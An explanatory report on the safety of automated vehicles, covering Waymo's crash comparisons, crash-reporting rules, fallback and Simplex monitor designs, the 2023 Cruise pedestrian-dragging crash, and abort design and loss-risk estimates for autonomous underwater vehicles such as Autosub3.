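Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which it did with the reinsurance company Swiss Re. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% below those of human drivers in general and 90% below those of people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so old cars explain little of the difference.

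Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It defends the average driver, which includes drunk and distracted people, as the right benchmark for measuring its effect on the roads as they are. That benchmark is reasonable for judging positive risk balance, but beating it does not establish that the cars meet the competent and careful driver test.

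The comparison also leaves out freeway driving for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. None of the five areas gets much snow. A good result on these streets is therefore weak evidence of safety on freeways or in snowy winters.

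Even within the five areas, the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar everywhere, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo can therefore claim a 90% reduction in San Francisco but only 71% in Phoenix, although its own rates in the two cities are close.

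People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo therefore raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without the adjustment, that rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction to about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still shows an 82% reduction, so under-reporting cannot explain Waymo's advantage, though it does affect its size.

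Robotaxis have no occupants to injure when they drive empty between trips. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only robotaxis with people aboard, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. This preprint compares the outcomes of crashes, not how often they occur, so it cannot be used to correct Waymo's rates per mile. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied.

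Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it assesses every new version before release. But suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes. The fleet drives 5 million miles in about nine days, over which Waymo would expect 3 or 4 injury crashes with the old version and 6 or 7 with the new one. That difference could easily be chance. After six weeks it would expect about 17 and 34, and the difference would be clear, but the update would already have caused about 17 extra injury crashes. A doubling of the death rate could go unnoticed for years.

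### A fault that the average hides

A fault confined to a rare situation may never show up in a fleet's crash total. In an invented example, a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 70 injury crashes, where human drivers would have 390. Once every 50,000 miles, or 2,000 times a year, one of its cars comes to a junction where a police officer is directing traffic against the lights. Human drivers injure someone at one in 10,000 of these junctions, but the fleet's software misreads the officer's gestures and its cars injure someone at one in 500. The fault causes four of the fleet's 70 injury crashes, where human drivers would cause 0.2 a year at the same junctions.

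If the company fixes the fault, its total falls from 70 to about 66, and its advantage over human drivers rises from 82% to 83%. A yearly count of 70 often varies by about 8 by chance, so nobody could detect the fault from the total. Yet at these junctions the fleet is 20 times as dangerous as human drivers. The company could find the problem only by recording every encounter with a traffic officer, including harmless ones, and checking what the car did.

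Philip Koopman similarly complains in Infobae that dashboards of aggregate figures can serve as publicity and make unusual cases seem less important. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed around school buses and in construction zones while the company's overall injury figures stayed good.

### What simulation adds

Engineers can simulate a car's encounter with a traffic officer 2,000 times in an afternoon. They can vary the officer's gestures, the light and the traffic, and repeat the whole set after each software update. On a test track they can run fewer cases, but with real sensors and brakes. Both kinds of test measure how often the car fails per encounter. Developers can use real driving to measure how often encounters happen per mile, then multiply the two rates to get failures per mile. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario tests as supplements to road testing, but expected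 some uncertainty to remain.

Deaths are too rare to study from Waymo's road record, so its researchers used simulation. They reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is encouraging, but because the study started from crashes that human drivers had, it could not reveal a kind of crash that only a robotaxi would have, such as one caused by stopping on railway tracks.

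The results also depend on how well the simulator matches reality. Engineers can check this by running the same test on a track and in simulation. Braking is fairly easy to check. If the real car stops in 10 metres and the simulated one in 9.8, the error is small enough for a claim with a 2-metre margin. Sensors are harder, because the software has to make the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones. For the pedestrian behind the van, engineers could compare how soon the car detects a dummy in a dark coat on the track and in the simulator, under the same lighting. They also have to compare simulated pedestrians with recordings of real ones, who may hesitate less.

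A simulator that matches real tests on a dry road may still be wrong about a wet one. Engineers can also adjust a simulator until it reproduces results they already have, so a correct prediction made before a track test is better evidence. An approval authority applying the 2026 UN rules could pick a few of the manufacturer's simulated cases, including some near the limits of the operational design domain, and repeat them with the real car.

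### Who has to report what

Most American data on crashes involving automated driving systems come from reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to file since 2021. IIHS notes that NHTSA designed the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Companies originally had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. An amendment that took effect in 2025 brought the property damage threshold closer to that for police reports, often about $1,000.

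The change makes comparisons of raw totals from before and after 2025 misleading. Raw totals are also a poor guide to danger because they grow with mileage and include many trivial contacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates. Comparisons with human drivers also need to count crashes the same way for both. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi fleet's crashes per mile are counted the second way, so comparing them with the first figure would make the robotaxis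 in this example look twice as dangerous as they are.

Companies fill in the reports themselves and don't always do it the same way. Jang found that Waymo entered "none" as the driver of its driverless cars, while Cruise, a competitor that General Motors owned, entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched only for "none" would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a poor measure of damage, because companies tow robotaxis that cannot resume driving, even if they are barely scratched.

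The companies' written accounts can also mislead. Jang used an AI model to classify the crashes from these accounts. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only 7 that way, apparently because it followed the company's framing. Teoh and colleagues had people read the accounts instead, but they consider that method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

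Waymo's crash comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. For example, it excludes a crash in which a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other. It also leaves out harms that are not crashes, such as blocking an ambulance.

The 2026 UN rules require reports on crashes and on how vehicles perform in service, while the American Standing General Order covers only crashes. But UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so there are no reports under it. If the United States doesn't copy the rules into law, as Sidley expects, the public will still learn about Waymo's American crashes through the Standing General Order, but will know its mileage only as long as the company chooses to publish it.

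## What should a vehicle do when it cannot continue safely?

Even an automated vehicle with a good crash record will sometimes break down or drive into conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD). If nobody is on board to take over, its designers must decide in advance what it will do.

### Why a car cannot just switch off

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state after a fault. Air pressure keeps railway brakes released, for example, so they engage if a hose bursts, and the rails keep steering the train while it slows.

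A car on a motorway cannot easily reach a safe state. At 30 m/s, about 67 mph, a car that lost all power could roll for a kilometre or more with nothing steering it. Brakes that came on automatically, like a train's, would not solve the problem, because a car braking at 6 m/s² would still need 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop. The road might bend in that distance, and the car would end up stationary in a fast lane.

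The car therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working long enough after a fault to reach a safe state. Its steering, brakes and some of its sensors must keep working for at least those 5 seconds after any single fault, and for longer if the car has to cross two lanes to the hard shoulder. A delivery robot moving at walking pace on a pavement can usually just stop.

### From fault to recovery

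A car has to detect a problem before it can begin a fallback. Its computer can check its own voltages, temperatures and messages many times a second, so it usually notices a dead radar at once. Leaving the ODD is harder to detect, because the car has to recognise a situation that its software may not understand, such as an active construction zone. California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly entered such zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

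The car then has to determine what it can still do. In a filing to a California regulator, Cruise (2024) included the scale its robotaxis used for this.

| Degraded state | What still works | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything; a minor fault needs attention | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Driving and fallback, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip under stricter limits and returns to the depot |
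| 3 | Driving, but with reduced performance that puts driving or fallback at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Only a secondary driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from dangerous places such as junctions |
| 5 | None of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

The worse the fault, the less choice the car has about where to stop. The scale covers only faults in the car, so it would not include a car with no faults that has a person trapped underneath it.

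In states 3 to 5, the manoeuvre ends in the minimal risk condition, with the car parked and its hazard lights flashing, and staff come to collect it. Until they arrive, the car is an obstacle, so other drivers need a warning. American truck drivers who stop on a highway shoulder have to put out warning triangles or flares, which a driverless truck cannot do. Federal regulators now allow such trucks to flash beacons mounted on the cab instead. Land Line, the magazine of the truckers' association OOIDA, quotes the association's president calling this a relaxation of safety standards. A beacon works at once and nobody has to walk along the road to place it, but a triangle well behind the truck gives drivers more time to react.

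### Backups that fail together

If the brake booster fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still slow the car by pushing hard on the pedal. A driverless car needs a second device that can apply the brakes, a second motor or set of motor windings for steering, a second power supply, and a second computer that can at least bring the car to a stop.

The UN's braking rules are changing to reflect this. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026) describes proposed amendments to the rules for cars that would set requirements for secondary and parking brakes on vehicles with automated driving systems, and would let manufacturers disable the brake pedal while the system drives. For heavier vehicles, the secondary brake requirements in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13* (2026) include adjustable braking force and control of the steering. A secondary brake that worked only at full force could make a bus skid.

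Two backups are much less useful if one event can disable both. Suppose each of two braking channels fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips. But if one failure in 100 comes from a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared battery or a technician who makes the same mistake on both, they fail together about once in a million trips. That is 100 times as often, and a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

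Engineers reduce common causes of failure by separating components. They use two batteries, run the cables along different sides of the car and buy the computers from different suppliers. Software is harder to separate, because two different programs may both fail to detect the same unusual pedestrian if their makers trained them on similar recordings.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can test the neural networks that drive a car but can prove very little about them. Run-time assurance therefore adds a simple, trusted monitor that takes control from the complex controller before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered.

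Simplex has two controllers. The advanced controller normally drives the car and can be arbitrarily complex. The trusted controller might only brake in a straight line, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor checks the car's situation many times a second and applies a switching rule that gives control to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the car safe.

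Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, about 34 mph, towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it at 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 m

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller before the car is within 21.75 metres of the obstacle. If it waits until 20 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 10 mph, even though the trusted controller works perfectly.

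The rule also needs a margin. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks. With another 0.5 metres for error in the measured distance and 1 metre of clearance at the end, the monitor should switch at 24.75 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the stopping distance alone is about 31 metres. A monitor that cannot measure grip has to assume the worst grip, so it will sometimes brake unnecessarily on a dry road.

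If the car starts in a safe state, and the trusted controller can keep it safe from every state in which the monitor might switch, no mistake by the advanced controller can cause the kind of accident the monitor covers. Engineers can prove this without understanding the neural network, but the guarantee holds only if the monitor detects the obstacle.

### What Synergistic Simplex found

Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, applies the idea to a car whose neural network fails to detect an obstacle. Its monitor uses lidar, a laser scanner, with a simple geometric method that is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

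y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the method. This condition also limits how fast the car can safely go. With illustrative values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the monitor is certain to detect a standing adult 1.7 metres tall from 80 metres away, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only from 10 metres. With the same brakes as before, and no margin, the car could stop within 10 metres only from about 22 mph or less.

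Perception Simplex often brakes unnecessarily because its monitor cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) lets the monitor and the neural network exchange information. The network sends the monitor the lane positions, so the monitor can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, ease off the accelerator for one in the next lane and take no action for anything further away. The monitor also alerts the car's planning software to obstacles the network missed, which may leave time to steer round them.

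Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator, in daylight and without traffic. They mimicked a car failing to detect a parked obstacle by replaying commands from a run on an empty road.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
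| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle beside the lane, so the benefit of Synergistic Simplex there was fewer needless stops. A car using it did not get past an obstacle in its own lane in this simulator, which ended each run once emergency braking had stopped the car. In a second simulator, where the planning software could use the monitor's warnings, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. Bansal and colleagues have not yet run both directions of communication in the same car.

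Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence, since they rule out only collision rates above about one in four. The safety claim depends mainly on the proof, which assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, that the sensors and brakes work, and that the network has found the lanes correctly. The first assumption excludes much of city driving. In the braking example, the car takes 2.7 seconds to stop, during which a cyclist coming towards it at 5 m/s would cover 13.5 metres.

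A monitor may also share the perception fault it is meant to catch. If the monitor and the system it checks rely on the same dirty lidar, both may miss the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues prove that, in software, the guarantee fails if the monitor uses information from a step that also feeds the network's obstacle detector, because one error there can mislead both. They therefore prohibit the monitor from using such information.

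The monitor is allowed to use lane detection because neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. But in the simulated car, one neural network finds both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Fog or an odd camera angle could cause errors in both at once, and the monitor might then place a real obstacle in the wrong lane.

Their formulas show that Synergistic Simplex can be less safe than Perception Simplex, the design it replaces. Suppose that both lane detection and obstacle detection have failed. The lane error alone would cause an accident half the time, the missed obstacle alone would cause one 80% of the time, and the lane error misleads the monitor half the time. The chance of an accident is then 90% with the network alone, 70% with Synergistic Simplex and 50% with Perception Simplex. These inputs are invented, but the order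 holds in general. When both kinds of detection fail, Synergistic Simplex is never safer than Perception Simplex. Its designers accept this in exchange for fewer needless stops.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi waited at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash that followed in a report attached to Cruise's filing. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) re-examined the same material and advised readers to assume that it shows Cruise in the best possible light.

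When the light turned green, both cars moved off. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would leave its lane in time, so it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing. Koopman thinks the acceleration may have broken a California law that requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

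| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
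| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It sets off again with her underneath |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the robotaxi's path. It did not check whether they would hit each other, although its predictions indicated a collision almost two seconds before it happened. It eventually braked for an unidentified object rather than for a person it was tracking.

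Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided hitting her, since the Nissan had hit her two seconds before that point. A human driver who reacted only when she landed in the lane would have braked too late, because reacting would have taken more than a second. But Exponent accepted that some drivers would have started braking when they saw the collision beside them.

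The dragging resulted from two further mistakes. Cruise's collision software chose its response partly by where the car had been hit, which it inferred from the object's last known position. Just before contact, the lidar sensors it used to track objects could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but the rule for this apparent side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane.

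The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this rule would have allowed it to stay there. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the spot. The car would probably have stayed still if the software had correctly identified either the impact or the lane.

The software's failure to identify a pedestrian made no difference to this decision, because Cruise had programmed it to treat anything the car hit, other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object, as a possible person. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, even though, under those rules, it might have hit somebody.

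The car reached 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but no system on the car had recognised that she was there. The car stopped because her body resisted its motion and made a wheel slip, and software that checked for mechanical faults detected the mismatch in wheel speeds. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

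Exponent found no broken part or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The collision software relied on the same object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, so it had the same perception error. A badly designed Simplex monitor might have this problem too.

### The corrected rule

Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems. With the new version, the robotaxi would have stayed still after hitting the pedestrian, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). The report does not give the exact conditions under which the new software keeps a vehicle still.

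Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's fleet had driven just over 5 million miles. At that rate, the company should have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions, so it could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem. Engineers could have staged the situation on a track with a dummy lying in front of the car.

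Koopman proposes a broader rule that after a collision, the car should not move until it knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath, and should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. They would have needed a little longer to understand what they saw, but even a half-minute delay would have had little downside.

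Cruise had reasons to clear the lane quickly. People had criticised its cars for blocking traffic and fire crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design. A stationary car can also cause another crash. But on a city street with a 25 mph limit, a car that has hit something that might be a person should stay stopped despite that risk. Separately, Cruise's managers failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and that failure contributed to the loss of its permit.

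### When a stop is dangerous

Koopman points out that the minimal risk condition, despite its name, does not have to carry the lowest possible risk. The robotaxi ended its manoeuvre in a stable, stopped condition with the pedestrian still trapped under it.

Whether a car should stay or move depends on its surroundings and how long it would be stopped there. On the light-rail tracks in San Diego, waiting a few minutes could have left the Waymo in front of a train, so even a damaged car should crawl forward if it can detect that the way is clear. In a burning tunnel or rising floodwater, passengers may be safer if the car keeps going. But after a collision, moving one metre can kill somebody. Designers could make the car stay still by default after any contact and move only for a short list of more urgent dangers, such as an approaching train.

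Stopping can also be dangerous when a whole fleet does it, even if it is safe for one car, as when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars standing at dark traffic lights in December 2025. Dozens of stopped cars can block an ambulance, while a single one is usually an inconvenience.

### The UN fallback rules

The 2026 UN rules use "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal risk" because a stop can reduce a risk without minimising it. A May 2026 draft amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) was still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the tables. A parallel amendment to the global technical regulation, also on GlobalAutoRegs, specified a deceleration of 4 m/s² in the same entries. From 30 m/s, a stop at that rate takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres, so the backup brakes, steering and power would have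 to last at least that long.

The amendment to the global regulation also specified video from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. Such a recording, triggered at the moment of impact in the Cruise crash, would have shown the robotaxi drive off with the pedestrian underneath but ended before the robotaxi finally stopped.

Some fallback questions remain open. In April 2026, the drafters recommended deleting an explanation of one paragraph because they had not fully explored how fallback would differ between two categories of vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have since proposed a clearer rule for systems that hand control back to a person. If too little time remained for the handover, the system would have to bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition instead of simply starting to switch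 itself off.

The drafters have also disagreed about which stops a manufacturer must report. The reporting rules cover vehicles that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition when they need one. In an April 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE argued that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way there, such as another driver having to swerve. SAE also pointed out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place.

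The lack of a definition is a fair objection, because if each manufacturer decided what "unsafe" meant, an honest company could report far more unsafe stops than a careless one. But on SAE's reading, a robotaxi that stopped on railway tracks and got away before the train came might never appear in the reports on failed fallback, and regulators need that kind of warning before somebody dies. The drafters could avoid the word "unsafe" by requiring manufacturers to report every fallback stop on rails, in a junction, in a live motorway lane or across the entrance to a fire station, all places that an outsider could check on a map.

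## How do undersea vehicles fail safely out of contact?

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) may have to handle an entire emergency before anyone knows that something has gone wrong, whereas a robotaxi that breaks down can usually send its location to its staff.

### Why nobody can tell it to stop

Seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. The depth of water that weakens a radio signal to 37% of its strength is roughly

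δ = 250/√f metres

where f is the frequency in hertz. At 10 kHz, well below the frequencies that broadcasters use, δ is 2.5 metres, so only 2% of the signal's strength remains 10 metres down. At Wi-Fi frequencies, about a centimetre of water weakens the signal as much as those 2.5 metres do. Navies can send very low frequency messages to submerged submarines, but their transmitters need aerials hundreds of metres long, so the submarine cannot reply in the same way.

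Sound travels much further under water, and its speed there is about 1,500 m/s. A command to an AUV 3 km away takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the confirmation takes another 2 seconds to return. Transmission adds to this delay, since a modem that sends 500 bits a second needs 2 seconds to send a 1,000-bit message.

A slow vehicle could tolerate these delays if the link were dependable. But echoes from the surface and the seabed garble the message, propeller noise can drown it out, and layers of warm and cold water bend the sound, sometimes so far that it misses the vehicle.

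An operator who receives no confirmation cannot tell whether the vehicle missed the command or the reply was lost. The operator has to send the command again, so designers should choose commands that do no harm when a vehicle receives them twice, such as "surface" rather than "climb 10 metres", which could make the vehicle climb 20 metres if repeated.

### What makes an AUV abort

Because the communication link is poor, designers program the vehicle to abort on its own. The figures for the small survey AUV described here are illustrative.

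A watchdog timer aborts the mission if the computer freezes. The main program has to reset the timer every second, and if it fails to for 10 seconds, a separate circuit starts the abort. Longer timers limit the whole mission, for example by bringing the vehicle to the surface after 12 hours whatever it is doing.

A watchdog only detects that the program has stopped running. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) lists the faults of a research AUV that Britain's National Oceanography Centre built and operated. On one mission, Autosub3 spent most of its time circling at depth because a new rudder actuator had failed. A program can keep resetting its watchdog throughout such a mission, so the vehicle also needs to check that it is getting closer to its next waypoint.

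The depth limit protects the hull. If the AUV can descend at 1 m/s and needs 20 seconds to detect that it has crossed the limit, drop a weight and stop sinking, it could go up to 20 metres too deep. Designers have to set the limit at least that far above the depth the hull can survive, with more room for sensor error. An altitude limit keeps the vehicle from hitting the seabed, and the vehicle measures its altitude by bouncing sound off the bottom.

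The battery level at which an AUV must turn back depends on the currents it will meet on the return. Suppose it moves at 1.5 m/s through the water and a current of 0.3 m/s helps it on the way out. It then travels at 1.8 m/s over the ground going out but only 1.2 m/s coming back, so the return takes 60% of the total time and about 60% of the energy. An AUV that turned round with half its energy left would not get home.

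A leak detector can be as simple as two electrodes that complete a circuit when water bridges them. The vehicle has to respond quickly to a leak, because water adds weight and may soon disable the electronics. Dropping 10 kg of lead gives the vehicle about 9 kg of lift, so if it has taken in more than about 9 litres of water, it would sink even after dropping the lead.

Not every problem justifies ending the mission, so the responses are usually graded.

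| What the AUV detects | What it does |
|---|---|
| Seabed closer than 5 metres | Climbs and continues |
| Battery down to the return reserve | Stops the survey and heads for the recovery point |
| No acoustic message for an hour | Surfaces under its own power and calls by satellite |
| Depth limit passed, water in the hull or a frozen computer | Releases its ballast |

In *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Siil (2021) built similar graded responses into a separate "resilience module" and tested the approach on a simulated AUV that leads underwater tours. The module checks the route before departure, monitors the tour, and issues warnings or makes small corrections. As a last resort, it permanently overrides the vehicle's autonomy. This may make the mission fail, but it prevents software that has already failed once from regaining control with nobody watching.

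Releasing ballast should work without power or software. In a common design, an electromagnet holds the weight, so the weight drops if the power fails. Some vehicles add a metal link that corrodes through in seawater after a set time.

Once the AUV surfaces, it gets a GPS position and sends it by satellite, while a flashing light and a radio beacon help the recovery ship find it. If it never reaches the surface, searchers can listen for its acoustic pinger, which has its own battery.

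### When surfacing is dangerous

Under an ice shelf, a vehicle that drops its ballast rises until the ice stops it, possibly tens of kilometres from open water. Autosub2, the predecessor of Autosub3, disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. Before a mission under ice, operators should disable any abort that makes the vehicle rise and have it return along its outward route instead. If the propeller fails, though, the vehicle may have no safe response left.

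A ship overhead is a danger to a surfacing autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), and a large AUV can endanger a small boat. An AUV floating up from 100 metres at 1 m/s takes 100 seconds to surface, and a ship at 15 knots travels about 770 metres in that time. Listening for propellers before dropping ballast helps, but a ship that was far away then can still be overhead when the AUV surfaces. An AUV rising under power can stop or turn away, so it should keep its ballast as long as its propeller and rudder work.

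An AUV's propeller can injure a diver, its hull can hit a diver above it as it rises, and its ballast can fall on a diver below. The AUV should first stop its propeller. If it then floats almost level, the crew can approach it, but an AUV with strong buoyancy will start to rise as soon as the propeller stops. Keeping divers out of the area is safer than relying on any abort setting.

### Autosub3 under the ice

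Few operators have lost enough vehicles to calculate how often a fault leads to a loss, so the team behind Autosub3 asked experts to estimate it. Eight experts from outside the National Oceanography Centre read descriptions of 63 faults from earlier missions and estimated the chance that each would lead to the loss of the vehicle in four environments. The centre's own experts assessed the faults from the last few missions.

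Averaging the eight outsiders' answers with equal weight shows how much the surroundings matter.

| Where the fault happens | Average estimate of the chance of loss | Lowest and highest expert |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 2% | 0.2% and 7% |
| Coastal water | 3% | 0.3% and 10% |
| Sea ice | 11% | 2% and 28% |
| Ice shelf | 26% | 7% and 39% |

The experts disagreed widely, so Brito and Griffiths kept an optimistic and a pessimistic model for each environment instead of merging everyone's answers. In one fault, a network failure cut off the emergency release for 403 seconds, and the vehicle aborted. This would have been a minor nuisance in open water, but even the optimists put the chance of losing the vehicle under an ice shelf at 73%.

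To estimate survival over distance, Brito and Griffiths adapted a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It multiplies together the chances of getting past each point where something went wrong:

S(r) = ∏ (1 − pᵢ/nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of past missions that got at least as far as fault i, and pᵢ is the experts' probability that the fault would be fatal. The product covers every fault up to distance r. The ordinary method would set pᵢ to 1 for a loss and 0 for a survival, so it would have predicted certain survival for Autosub3, which had never been lost.

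In an invented example, ten missions reach 10 km, where one has a fault with a 30% chance of destroying the vehicle. The estimated chance of getting past that point is 1 − 0.3/10, or 97%. Only four missions reach 50 km, where one has a fault with a 40% chance of destroying the vehicle. The estimated chance of getting past 50 km after reaching it is 1 − 0.4/4, or 90%, so the chance of getting past both points is about 87%. Because few missions go that far, the estimate is least certain at long distances, where the vehicle is hardest to rescue.

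The method also showed how far the team should monitor the vehicle in open water before sending it under the ice. If many faults occur in the first few kilometres, they occur where the ship can still recover the vehicle.

Before a campaign, the vehicle's owner sets an acceptable probability of loss, based on the vehicle's price and the costs of operating and replacing it. If the estimated probability is higher, the team has to reduce the risk or drop missions. In January 2009, Autosub3 began work under the ice shelf of Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. Three missions took it about 180 km under the ice as planned, but on the next it suffered a heavy impact 55 km in. Sound would take 37 seconds to reach the ship from there, and the distance is far beyond the range of ordinary acoustic modems.

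Autosub3 got out by itself. After the team updated the estimate, the owner judged the risk acceptable and authorised the two remaining missions. The vehicle returned from both, and by the end it had covered 510 km under the ice.

One successful campaign is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate, because a vehicle with a 20% chance of loss still comes back four times out of five. The raw fault record would also have been a poor guide to the risk. Autosub3 had a fault about every 32 km, which suggests 16 faults in 510 km. If each had a 26% chance of being fatal, the vehicle would have had about a 1% chance of surviving. But most of those faults came from trials designed to expose the vehicle's weaknesses, and engineers could fix what they found. Such assessments rest on judgement as much as on statistics, as Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) acknowledge in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous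 Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*.

These studies estimate the chance of losing the vehicle, which is different from the chance of harming a person. Autosub3 could have been lost under the ice without hurting anybody, while an AUV that surfaced under a dinghy might kill someone and suffer only minor damage. The owner could reasonably weigh the loss of the vehicle in terms of money, but that would be the wrong way to set an acceptable risk to divers.

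Protecting the AUV can also conflict with protecting people. In a busy harbour, surfacing after an abort protects the owner's property but puts people on the surface at risk. An AUV that settles on the bottom is harder to recover, but in many places it is safer for everyone else.

### What the standards cover

ISO 20682, *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (February 2026), covers sensors, navigation, communication and other parts that directly affect the mission. It includes fault trees, simulation, search and recovery, and safety cases.

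The standard does not cover underwater gliders, batteries or electric motors, and it assumes that the batteries and motors work within their safe range, so it leaves out the risk of a battery fire on the recovery ship. It also defines "abort" narrowly, as ending a processing activity in a computer in a controlled manner. A designer still has to decide what the vehicle itself should do after an abort.

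An example in the standard gives a control plane, the fin that steers an AUV, a 97.9% chance of working, a 2% chance of failing to move and a 0.1% chance of moving wrongly. The 2% is a judgement based on a few incidents, some involving squid or kelp. If a vehicle has four planes that fail independently, there is about a 92% chance that all four work. But kelp can jam more than one plane at once, and cars have the same problem of failures with a common cause.

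Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* covers autonomous and remotely controlled craft on or below the surface, but not tethered ones. The preliminary release of February 2017 requires independent verification throughout the vehicle's life. Designers rate the consequences of each system's failures separately for safety and for the mission, and the more demanding rating determines how thoroughly the system must be verified.

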